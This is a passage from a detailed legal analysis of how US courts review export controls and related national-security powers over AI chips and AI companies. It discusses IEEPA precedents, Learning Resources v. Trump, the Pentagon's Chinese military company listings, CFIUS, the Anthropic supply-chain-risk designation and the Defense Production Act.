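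Nvidia might also argue that the refusal was a bargaining move in a trade dispute. The judge could not consider this argument in an ultra vires case, because motive depends on facts. A due process claim would probably fail as well, since the license is discretionary and BIS needs only a rational basis for refusing it. If the real reason is classified, the judge might review it privately, and Nvidia would never learn it.

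The company could also ship the chips and raise its objections as a defense, but a sensible lawyer would advise against it. On a $250 million sale, the civil fine could reach $500 million, BIS could ban Nvidia from exporting, and the executives responsible could go to prison.

Even if Nvidia won its ultra vires claim, the court would send the application back, and BIS could write a proper letter and refuse again. Changji Esquel lost its appeal two years after its listing, and few chip buyers would wait that long.

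BIS's failure to answer an application is even harder to contest, because applicants can no longer sue over missed deadlines as they once could. Nvidia could ask a judge to order an official to perform a clear legal duty, but the test for such an order is about as strict as the test for ultra vires review.

If BIS had refused the same sale under IEEPA, the statute at issue in the tariff case *Learning Resources v. Trump*, Nvidia could have asked for ordinary review under the APA, as the window maker did in 1984. The outcome might then have been different.

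## How have courts treated the same kind of power under IEEPA?

Exporters can rarely get a court to review a license denial by BIS under ECRA. IEEPA gives the government much the same power over foreign trade but doesn't exempt its decisions from judicial review, so IEEPA cases show how judges rule when they are free to review. The government has won most of these cases over more than four decades. Challengers have done best when they relied on a limit in the statute's wording or the Constitution, and worst when they asked judges to reassess the danger.

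### How the statute works

In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts explains that a President using IEEPA must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. Against that threat, the President may then investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit eleven kinds of dealing, including buying, using, transferring, importing and exporting, so long as a foreign country or national has an interest in the property. These powers easily cover an AI chip that a Chinese company has agreed to buy.

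Having to declare an emergency restrains a President very little. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and Presidents usually do. The first one under IEEPA, which President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, is still in force. Justice Gorsuch cited a count of about 1.5 new emergencies a year since 1990. In the tariff litigation, the government argued that courts cannot review a declaration, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling that question. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the President can veto it.

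Another limit is more useful to challengers: a President may use IEEPA's powers only to deal with the declared threat. In May 2025 the US Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases, relied on this limit when it ruled against President Trump's tariffs over drug trafficking. The judges reasoned that a tax on ordinary imports puts pressure on a foreign government but does not itself deal with smuggling. No higher court adopted that reasoning, but it is the closest IEEPA comes to a rule against using a security power as a bargaining tool.

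The statute also puts four subjects largely beyond the President's reach:

- personal communications that transfer nothing of value;
- donations of food, clothing and medicine, although the President can override this one;
- information and informational materials, such as publications, films, artworks and news feeds;
- transactions that ordinarily go with travel.

Congress added the exception for informational materials in 1988, in an amendment by Representative Howard Berman, and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. The exception does not protect exports that the old export statute already controlled for national security. A processor is plainly not informational material, but an AI model's weights might be, and no court has decided whether they are.

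### Who signed the order

IEEPA has no provision on judicial review, so the APA applies by default. But the APA covers only agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it held that a President who misuses a discretionary power under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

In most IEEPA programs, the President signs a general order and an agency applies it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most sanctions, names the people whose property banks must freeze. Commerce has applied such orders to some technology transactions. Anyone the agency harms can sue under the APA and get the ordinary review that ECRA rules out.

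If the President's order names the target and leaves the agency nothing to decide, the challenger cannot sue under the APA. The challenger must instead sue the officials who enforce the order and argue that it violates the Constitution or is ultra vires. A White House that wanted to avoid APA review of a chip decision would therefore have a reason to put the details in the President's order.

### When IEEPA carried the export controls

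For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, the government controlled exports under IEEPA rather than a working export statute. The EAA lapsed for the last time in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared the lapse an emergency and told Commerce to keep enforcing the old regulations. Commerce later fined Micei, a Macedonian supplier of sporting and military goods, $126,000 and barred it from US exports for five years over transactions in 2003.

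In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce*, Judge Griffith (2010) explained that Micei had filed in the wrong court because the EAA's right of direct appeal to the D.C. Circuit had expired with the Act. The President could not revive that right by executive order, because only Congress can give a court jurisdiction. Since IEEPA had no provision on where to seek review, the APA applied and Micei could start in a federal district court.

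The ruling meant that a company Commerce punished between 2001 and 2018 could ask a judge whether the punishment was arbitrary, which ECRA no longer allows. The ruling is weaker authority than it looks, because Commerce did not argue that any exception to APA review applied. Commerce could also still withhold export data during the lapse. In 2003 the same court had let it do so under a secrecy provision of the expired Act, reasoning that Congress had accepted the President's use of IEEPA to keep the export control system going.

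According to WTTL's *Suit Claims BIS Lacks Legal Power to Impose Denial Orders* (2009), a trade newsletter report, Micei also argued that IEEPA did not let BIS impose an export ban on a company as a civil penalty. A ruling for Micei on that point would have taken away one of BIS's main enforcement tools. At the hearing, WTTL (2010) reported, the judges' questions appeared to reopen the broader issue of using IEEPA to maintain the old controls. But Judge Griffith's opinion said in passing that the practice was longstanding and consistent with what Congress expected, and suggested that IEEPA might well support many of the old rules. No court decided Micei's own challenge, because the company and BIS agreed to settle while it was pending in the district court.

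### Cases the government won

The Supreme Court first interpreted IEEPA in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, sued Iran for about $3.4 million that it said it was owed for work on a planned nuclear power plant, and obtained court orders freezing Iranian bank assets in the United States. In January 1981 the United States agreed to return Iran's assets and move claims like this one to an international tribunal in exchange for the release of the hostages. The President then canceled the firm's hold on the assets and suspended its lawsuit.

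The Court held that IEEPA authorized the President to cancel the hold, since "nullify" and "void" are among the listed powers. It found no authority in IEEPA for suspending the lawsuit, but upheld the suspension because Presidents had long settled such claims and Congress had accepted the practice. The justices also accepted that frozen assets can serve as a bargaining chip. This weakens the argument that a control is unlawful because the President means to trade it away, at least where the trade addresses the emergency.

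*Regan v. Wald* (1984) began when the Treasury stopped most Americans from paying for ordinary trips to Cuba in 1982, and Ruth Wald and other would-be travelers sued. When Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, it had let the President keep using an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, for restrictions already in force, without declaring a new emergency. The travelers argued that the 1982 restriction was new and so required an emergency declaration. The Court ruled for the Treasury by five votes to four, citing the traditional deference to the President and Congress in foreign policy. The dissenters thought Congress had meant to make Presidents use IEEPA's new procedure. The case shows that a court can interpret a procedural limit on the President so loosely that it has little effect.

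The Holy Land Foundation was the largest Muslim charity in the United States when OFAC froze its assets in December 2001, alleging that it funded Hamas. The foundation sued under both the APA and the Constitution. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision, reviewing only the record that the Treasury had compiled and allowing the Treasury to rely on intelligence reports and hearsay. An exporter would get this sort of review if Congress removed ECRA's exemption. The government would have to produce a record, but it would not have to meet the standards of a trial.

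### Cases the government lost in whole or in part

Later charities had more success challenging the procedure. In 2001 Congress gave the President power to block property while an investigation continued, according to the notes to the statute in *IEEPA* (2010). OFAC used this power in February 2006 to freeze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, without first finding that it supported terrorism. In August 2009 a federal judge in Ohio held that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, for which OFAC generally needed a warrant. The judge also found that OFAC had denied the charity due process by not telling it enough about the charges to answer them. The two sides later settled.

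In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2011), the Ninth Circuit reviewed OFAC's freeze on the property of an Oregon charity with ties to a Saudi one. The judges said that OFAC should have given timely reasons and considered either giving the charity an unclassified summary of the secret evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. They also found a Fourth Amendment violation. But the charity stayed on the sanctions list, because the evidence against it was sufficient and the judges thought better procedure would not have changed the result.

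These two rulings would help an American company that faced a freeze or a secret accusation, but probably not a foreign chip buyer with no presence in the United States. An exporter that is refused a license still owns its chips, so it would have difficulty arguing that the refusal was a seizure.

In August 2020 President Trump issued orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, citing the risk that Beijing could collect Americans' data. Both orders left Commerce to define the forbidden transactions, and Commerce in effect barred the apps from American app stores. WeChat users, many of whom relied on the app to speak with family in China, sued in San Francisco. In September a judge suspended the WeChat ban, finding that it raised serious First Amendment questions. The government had shown a general concern about China, but little evidence that banning the app for everyone was a suitable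 response.

In TikTok's own suit, a week after the WeChat ruling, a judge in Washington suspended the ban on new downloads because it probably violated IEEPA's exceptions by indirectly regulating informational materials and personal communications. A Pennsylvania judge reached a similar conclusion in October in a suit by people who made videos for the app. In December the Washington judge suspended the remaining restrictions, adding that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily by failing to consider an obvious alternative to a ban. That last finding rested on the APA, and a judge could not make it in an ECRA case. President Biden revoked the TikTok and WeChat orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on the main questions.

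In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled that IEEPA did not authorize OFAC to sanction some of the software behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. OFAC had sanctioned the service in 2022 after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds, and six users sued under the APA. Part of the service consisted of programs on a public network that nobody, including their creators, could change or switch off. IEEPA covers only property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the court held that these programs were not "property" because nobody could own them. The judges cited *Loper Bright* and declined to stretch the 1977 law to cover a new technology. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

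If Commerce had used IEEPA to refuse Nvidia's sale to the Shenzhen cloud company, Nvidia could have required Commerce to give a judge its record and could have challenged a one-line explanation as arbitrary. Nvidia would probably still have lost if the record held any credible evidence that the chips might reach the Chinese military. Even if Nvidia had won, Commerce could have refused the sale again. Compared with ECRA, IEEPA would have improved Nvidia's chances of getting reasons and a record much more than its chances of making the sale.

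Courts have ruled on IEEPA challenges at very different speeds. WeChat's users and TikTok won injunctions within two months of the President's orders, while KindHearts waited three and a half years for its ruling and the Tornado Cash users waited more than two. Judges moved fastest where a ban was about to cut off speech, and a delayed chip sale would not have that urgency.

Everyone who sued in these cases had lost money, property, the chance to travel or access to an app, and wanted the government to restrict less. The IEEPA rulings therefore offer little guidance on how courts would treat a plaintiff who thought the government had allowed too much.

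### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

In early 2025 President Trump declared two emergencies, over drug trafficking and over trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs*, no President had used IEEPA for a tariff before. Most goods from Canada and Mexico faced a 25% duty and most Chinese goods 10%. A second set of tariffs put a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. The President changed the rates often, and at one point the total duty on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

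Learning Resources and another small business sued in the federal district court in Washington and won a preliminary injunction. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, in *V.O.S. Selections*. They won there and again on appeal before the full Federal Circuit. The Supreme Court heard both cases together in November 2025.

On February 20, 2026, it held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The six did not agree on why:

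| Position | Justices |
|---|---|
| IEEPA's text does not authorize tariffs (Parts I, II-A-1 and II-B, the opinion of the Court) | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson |
| The major questions doctrine also rules them out (Parts II-A-2 and III, a plurality) | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett |
| Ordinary interpretation is enough, without that doctrine | Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson |
| IEEPA authorizes the tariffs | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito |

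The majority began with the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. The government conceded that a President has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so its case depended on IEEPA's authority to "regulate" importation. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, and none of IEEPA's other listed powers raises revenue. "Regulate" also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional. A lower court had upheld President Nixon's 1971 import surcharge under identical wording in the Trading with the Enemy Act, but the majority said that one limited ruling had not settled the phrase's meaning.

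The three-justice plurality also applied the *major questions doctrine*, which requires clear authorization before courts accept that Congress gave the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. The Court had previously used it to block student-loan cancellation worth $430 billion and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. Roberts noted the government's estimate that the tariffs had helped secure trade deals worth up to $15 trillion. He rejected an exception for emergency statutes because emergency powers tempt Presidents to find emergencies. He also rejected an exception for foreign affairs, at least where the Constitution gives the power to Congress alone.

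Justice Kagan reached the same result without the major questions doctrine. She counted 99 ways to combine IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing. Apart from the disputed power to regulate importation, the other 98 let the President restrict or control a transaction without collecting money. Justice Jackson relied on committee reports from 1941 and 1977, which described the power as one to control or freeze foreign property. Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in full but disagreed about the doctrine's source. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional powers, while Barrett sees it as part of reading a text in context.

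Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued in dissent that IEEPA authorized the tariffs. He noted that the Court had ruled unanimously in 1976 that a power to "adjust" imports includes charging fees on them, and that Congress passed IEEPA a year later. Both sides agreed that a President could block all imports from China, so Kavanaugh found it odd that the President could not charge one dollar on them. In a separate dissent, Thomas argued that Congress may freely delegate its power over foreign commerce because importing is a privilege rather than a right.

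The decision is named for *Learning Resources*, but the justices ordered that case dismissed and ruled for the challengers in *V.O.S. Selections*. Congress gave the Court of International Trade exclusive jurisdiction over suits that arise from tariff laws, so the district court in Washington should not have heard *Learning Resources*. An export restriction is not a tariff, so its challengers would normally start in a district court, as Micei should have.

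The Court did not say how importers would get their money back. *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs*, a summary by the law firm Troutman, reports that the President responded with a worldwide surcharge under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows a surcharge of at most 15% for up to 150 days.

### Does the reasoning reach export restrictions?

The ruling against tariffs under IEEPA almost certainly does not prevent the government from using the statute for an ordinary refusal to let goods leave the country. IEEPA names the power to "prevent or prohibit" exportation, so the government would not need to read that power into the word "regulate". Justice Kagan described limits on the quantity or quality of imports as a natural use of the statute, and called its delegation generous. Export controls also have a history under IEEPA that tariffs lacked, since the statute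 supported the whole dual-use system for most of a quarter century with Congress's knowledge.

Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine. Three others thought it unnecessary and have objected to it before, and the three dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs at all. Gorsuch, its most committed defender, accepted that it may have less force where the President shares authority with Congress. Keeping military technology from a rival country is a more plausible example of shared authority than imposing tariffs on imported toys.

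The opposing argument starts with Kavanaugh's warning about the plurality's logic. He wrote that import quotas rest on the same words as the tariffs did and can matter even more to the economy. If size alone triggers the major questions doctrine, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips would seem to trigger it too. Gorsuch also read *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the leading precedent for broad foreign-affairs delegations, narrowly. That case upheld an arms embargo on two countries at war with each other, under a statute that limited the goods and required a presidential finding. A President who used IEEPA to ration computing power to every country, in exchange for investment or trade concessions, would go far beyond that. The majority expressly declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, which leaves room for such a challenge.

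I expect that challenge to fail on the present Court, because the prohibition is in the text and few justices would disregard it. A challenge to a charge on exports may have a better chance, since six justices joined the majority's point about the constitutional ban on export taxes.

The ruling matters more for how the justices approached the statute. They decided for themselves whether IEEPA authorized the tariffs, without deferring to the President's reading. The plurality also required the government to show clear authority. Under ECRA, the challenger instead has to show a clear prohibition. Even the major questions doctrine would not help much there, since a challenger can use it to show only that Congress never clearly granted a power.

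### Uses of IEEPA for AI

ECRA covers the export of goods, software and technology, but not money, so the government turned to IEEPA to stop American investors from financing Chinese AI developers. President Biden declared an emergency in Executive Order 14105 in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on January 2, 2025. The rule bans some investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and requires investors to report others.

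For AI, the rule depends partly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An American investor may not fund a covered Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 10<sup>24</sup> if the data are mainly biological sequences. The investor must notify the Treasury if the model is trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The rule also bars funding for AI meant for military use or mass surveillance, regardless of compute.

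The Treasury asked for public comment twice before it finished its outbound investment rule, which BIS seldom does for major chip controls. An investor could sue the Treasury under the APA and argue, for example, that the threshold is arbitrary. It would be harder to argue that IEEPA does not cover investment at all, because the statute lists "acquisition". That argument also matters less in practice now, because Congress gave outbound investment controls a separate basis in the Defense Production Act in December 2025.

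The second use concerns cloud computing. A foreign developer can rent American chips without importing any, and BIS long treated such rental as a service outside export licensing. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered Commerce to make cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are. The order relied on an emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. A rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 would require American providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses. It would also let Commerce restrict service to foreign customers or countries that the department linked to cyberattacks.

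The proposal would also require providers to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. That part drew on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identification requirement has firmer support, because Trump's 2021 order calls for it and IEEPA expressly lets the President require people to keep and hand over records of covered transactions.

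Cloud providers would have two main objections in court. First, they could object that the duties fall on American companies for dealings that mostly take place inside the United States. IEEPA's scope answers much of this, since the law covers anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Second, they could argue that renting out computing time transfers no property, and *Van Loon* gives this a little support. But a cloud company owns its servers, signs contracts and can cut a customer off, which nobody could do with the Tornado Cash programs.

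BIS issued its November 2026 rule on remote use of chips under the export regulations rather than IEEPA, so a cloud provider that challenges the rule has to overcome ECRA's exemption from the APA. If Commerce had imposed the same limits under IEEPA, the provider could have asked a district judge to examine Commerce's reasons.

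## Do courts cope when they may review other national-security decisions?

Supporters of ECRA's exemption argue that judges are poorly placed to weigh military risk or handle secret evidence. Congress left several other national-security powers open to review, and the lawsuits over them show how well judges do both. The nearest comparison to chip licensing is the Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies," which includes Tencent and Alibaba. Commerce has cleared both companies to buy American AI chips.

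### How the Pentagon's list works

Congress ordered the first version of the list in 1998, in section 1237 of the annual defense bill. The current version is based on section 1260H of the defense bill for fiscal 2021, which requires the Secretary of Defense to name every Chinese military company operating in the United States. A company qualifies if the People's Liberation Army or one of several Chinese state bodies owns it, controls it or has a close association with it. It also qualifies if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defense industry, for example because it knowingly accepts certain state aid for science and technology.

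A section 1260H listing bars a company from Defense Department contracts and some other federal money and discourages customers, but it does not stop the company from buying American goods. Congress did not exempt these listings from the APA. In December 2024 it amended section 1260H to require a published justification for each company and to let the government show classified evidence to a judge privately. This procedure protects secrets while keeping the ordinary APA lawsuit, which Congress removed in ECRA.

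### Xiaomi and WuXi AppTec

The Department listed Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, under the older statute on January 14, 2021. An executive order barred Americans from buying shares in listed companies, and the ban was due to cover Xiaomi from March 15. The Department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. Judge Rudolph Contreras found that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the head of an infant-formula company. He also doubted that the matter was urgent, since the Department had barely used its listing power in two decades. The disputed facts were public, so he did not have to weigh intelligence. He suspended the listing on March 12, six weeks after Xiaomi sued, and in May the Department agreed to drop it.

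That May, Contreras ruled the same way for Luokung, a mapping company. In June President Biden replaced the share ban with one that used different criteria and a new Treasury list, which included neither company.

WuXi AppTec, which tests and manufactures drugs for other companies, earns about 70% of its revenue from American customers. When the Department listed it in June 2026, the published justification was a single sentence. WuXi had briefed officials in 2024 and 2025 and had filed a public-records request, but it first saw the Department's internal report after it sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) sets out the report's three findings and the source behind each:

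- Ownership: the Department believed that a Chinese state-linked fund owned 5.32% of WuXi. Its source actually listed WuXi shares as 5.32% of the fund's own portfolio. By WuXi's calculation, the fund had bought about $200,000 of stock, or 0.001% of the company.
- Ties to universities under China's defense-science agency: the Department described five sets of drug studies as partnerships between WuXi and the universities. Its source was a Chinese ministry's table of approvals, which named WuXi only as a third-party laboratory and listed other organizations as the applicants.
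- Ties to the army: the same table included one study at a People's Liberation Army hospital. The applicant was the Danish company Novo Nordisk, and WuXi's subsidiary was again one of the laboratories.

Chief Judge James Boasberg pointed out that the University of Michigan appeared in the same table in a more direct role than WuXi, so the Department's logic would have made the university a Chinese military company too. The government did not claim to have classified evidence that could fill the gaps.

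Boasberg applied a standard he called "extremely deferential," and the Department still lost. He compared the Department's findings with its own sources and found that they did not match, without deciding whether WuXi was dangerous. He suspended the listing on August 7, 57 days after WuXi sued, because customers were already leaving and the company could not recover its losses from the government. He set the company's bond at one dollar and left the Department free to list it again with an accurate justification.

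*Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on November 9 that the Pentagon had taken WuXi off its military company list. *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quoted the official notice, in which the Pentagon reserved the right to relist the company.

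### DJI and the blacked-out section

The drone maker DJI had a slower case and a less conclusive result. The Department first listed it in October 2022, rejected its petition for removal, and listed it again in January 2024 and January 2025, each time without warning. DJI sued in October 2024. It received a report explaining the 2025 listing, but officials had blacked out much of it, including everything under a heading about DJI's contribution to the Chinese defense industry. The government gave the district judge the full version privately, but the judge ruled for the Department in September 2025 without reading it.

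On August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit affirmed that ruling in part, reversed it in part and sent the case back. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. DOD*, rejected most of DJI's arguments:

- DJI had no due process claim, because it was still the market leader and could not show that the listing had largely shut it out of its business.
- A news article was enough evidence that DJI received state aid. It described the subsidies and tax breaks that came with an official recognition DJI did not deny having.
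- The Department did not have to explain why it had left out other companies, such as Volkswagen and Nissan, that DJI said were similar.

The Department lost on the blacked-out section because the district judge had filled the gap with the government's legal arguments and facts from elsewhere in the report. Under the *Chenery* principle, named after a 1940s Supreme Court case, a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave. The district judge now has to decide whether to read the classified version and whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of it.

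The appeal ruling came 22 months after DJI sued. By then the Department had listed DJI again in June 2026, giving new reasons, so a final victory over the 2025 listing might not help the company much. The Department won outright in another case in July 2025, when the district judge who heard DJI's case upheld the listing of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars.

If the *Chenery* principle applied to chip licenses, government lawyers could not defend a one-line refusal in court with new reasons. BIS would have to write its reasons down when it decided, even if only a judge could read them. That would be a modest burden, since a department that recommends a denial must already cite its grounds. The listing cases may still make judicial review look slightly better than it is, because companies with strong complaints and expensive lawyers are the most likely to sue.

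### What the owner of a wind farm may see

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses. The President can block or undo a purchase that threatens national security, and the statute bars courts from reviewing the President's actions and findings.

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small wind farm projects in Oregon, in or near restricted Navy airspace. CFIUS ordered construction to stop, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Neither told the company why. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the statutory bar on judicial review covered the President's decision but not the procedure that led to it. Because Ralls owned property in Oregon, due process entitled it to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance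 to rebut that evidence, but not to classified material.

That ruling came 22 months after Ralls sued, and in 2015 the company settled on terms that let it sell the projects. In 2018 Congress sent all lawsuits over CFIUS decisions to the D.C. Circuit and told the government to submit any necessary secret evidence to the judges privately.

The right recognized in *Ralls* would do little for a chip buyer in Shenzhen with no property or presence in the United States, but it might help an American data center owner if BIS revoked a license and left the company with a half-finished building.

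### The Anthropic designation

In 2026 two courts reviewed a security judgment about Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, each of which lets officials exclude a supplier from certain sensitive purchases.

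The two statutes led to challenges in two courts. The 2018 law requires challengers to petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, according to Lawfare, a national-security law site. Anthropic challenged the designation under the older law in a federal district court in California. The older law bars some lawsuits when the government limits disclosure of its decision, but there are several ways around that bar, according to another Lawfare analysis.

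In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government's designation of the company was arbitrary and that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged, in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Department has deployed it, and the government backed away from the claim. The law also required the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the record did not show that officials had considered any.

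The judge rejected Anthropic's ultra vires claim. Under a statute like ECRA, the company would also have lost its APA claims and could have won only on its constitutional claims.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed with her about the risk. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of a court managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Department. The majority found "ample support" for the Secretary's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Those judges had suggested at the hearing that the unpredictability of AI models and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to support it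 (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

Commentators disagree about which court was right. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

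Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California decision.

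Both courts reached a decision within seven months, and neither thought the subject too technical or sensitive to review. But they applied different statutes with different degrees of deference, and an exporter could not have predicted the outcome from knowing only that review was available.

### Directing compute inside the United States

Export licenses govern chips that leave the country. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed for the Korean War, could let the President direct the chips that stay. It gives the President two main powers over private production:

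- The priority power lets the government require a company to accept an order for the national defense and fill it before its other orders.
- The allocation power lets the government decide how to distribute materials, services and facilities. Before using either power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market.

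Presidents have delegated these powers to departments, and BIS runs the priority system for most industrial goods. If the Pentagon needed 50,000 processors for three months, it could place a priority order with a cloud company, which would have to serve it before its commercial customers. The Act would protect the company from those customers' claims for damages. A supplier can refuse an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. The second exception would have been contested if Hegseth had carried out his February threat to Anthropic that the Department might use the Act to obtain Claude without any restrictions.

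The Defense Production Act can also work as an export control. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act's allocation power to bar exports of some masks and medical gloves unless it approved them. A future administration could try the same with AI chips if it found that American defense needs required them.

Like ECRA, the Act has an exemption from the APA, but a narrower one. Section 709 exempts regulations under the Act from the APA's rulemaking and hearing provisions, sections 551 to 559. Officials must instead normally allow 30 days for comment, though they can waive this for a temporary rule in urgent circumstances. Section 709 does not mention sections 701 to 706, which lawsuits against agencies depend on, so a cloud company could probably ask a court whether an order was arbitrary or exceeded the statute. Few companies have tried. The government usually pays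 for what it orders, and most military suppliers want to keep its business.

Officials do not always need a formal order either. When Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over late jet deliveries, the manufacturer blamed the Vietnam War, during which officials had informally pressed it to put military work first. In 1976 the Fifth Circuit held that the Act could excuse delays caused by that pressure.

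Most of the Act's powers are temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing them. Its 2018 renewal ran to September 2025, although the section on CFIUS, which is part of the same Act, does not expire. The administration was still using the Act in late 2026:

- In June President Trump invoked it for munitions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.
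- In October the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries.

The refinery money came from Title III, the part of the Act that funds production rather than ordering it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) raises the question of political favoritism in such spending. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) blames both parties for stretching "national defense" until the Act became a general economic tool. If "national defense" already covers refineries, it would easily cover data centers.

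President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also used the Act to require developers to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including its security and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring these reports every quarter. The requirements rested on a power to gather information about defense industries, and a developer could have argued that this power did not cover permanent reporting on commercial AI. No court ruled on this question, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

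### The limit from *Youngstown*

In April 1952, with a strike about to halt steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three, 55 days after the seizure. No statute authorized the seizure, and five years earlier Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes.

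Justice Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard guide to such conflicts. It ranks a President's power as strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will. A priority order for computing time under the Defense Production Act would fall in the strongest category, but taking over a data center would not, because Congress let the 1950 Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The government might argue that the power to "allocate" facilities includes seizing them, but the justices who found no tariff power in the word "regulate" in *Learning Resources* would probably be skeptical.

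*Youngstown* also weakens the argument that courts are too slow for emergencies. The justices decided a wartime case about a vital industry in less than two months. They could decide it that quickly because the facts were public and the question was purely legal, which would rarely be true of a dispute over a single chip license.

### Five powers against four tests

| Power | Reasons | Record | Reversal by a court | Speed in the main cases |
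|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA | BIS gives a refused applicant its grounds, but nobody has to justify an approval publicly | BIS keeps licensing files confidential | Only for a plain breach of the statute or a constitutional violation | *Changji Esquel* lost two years after its listing |
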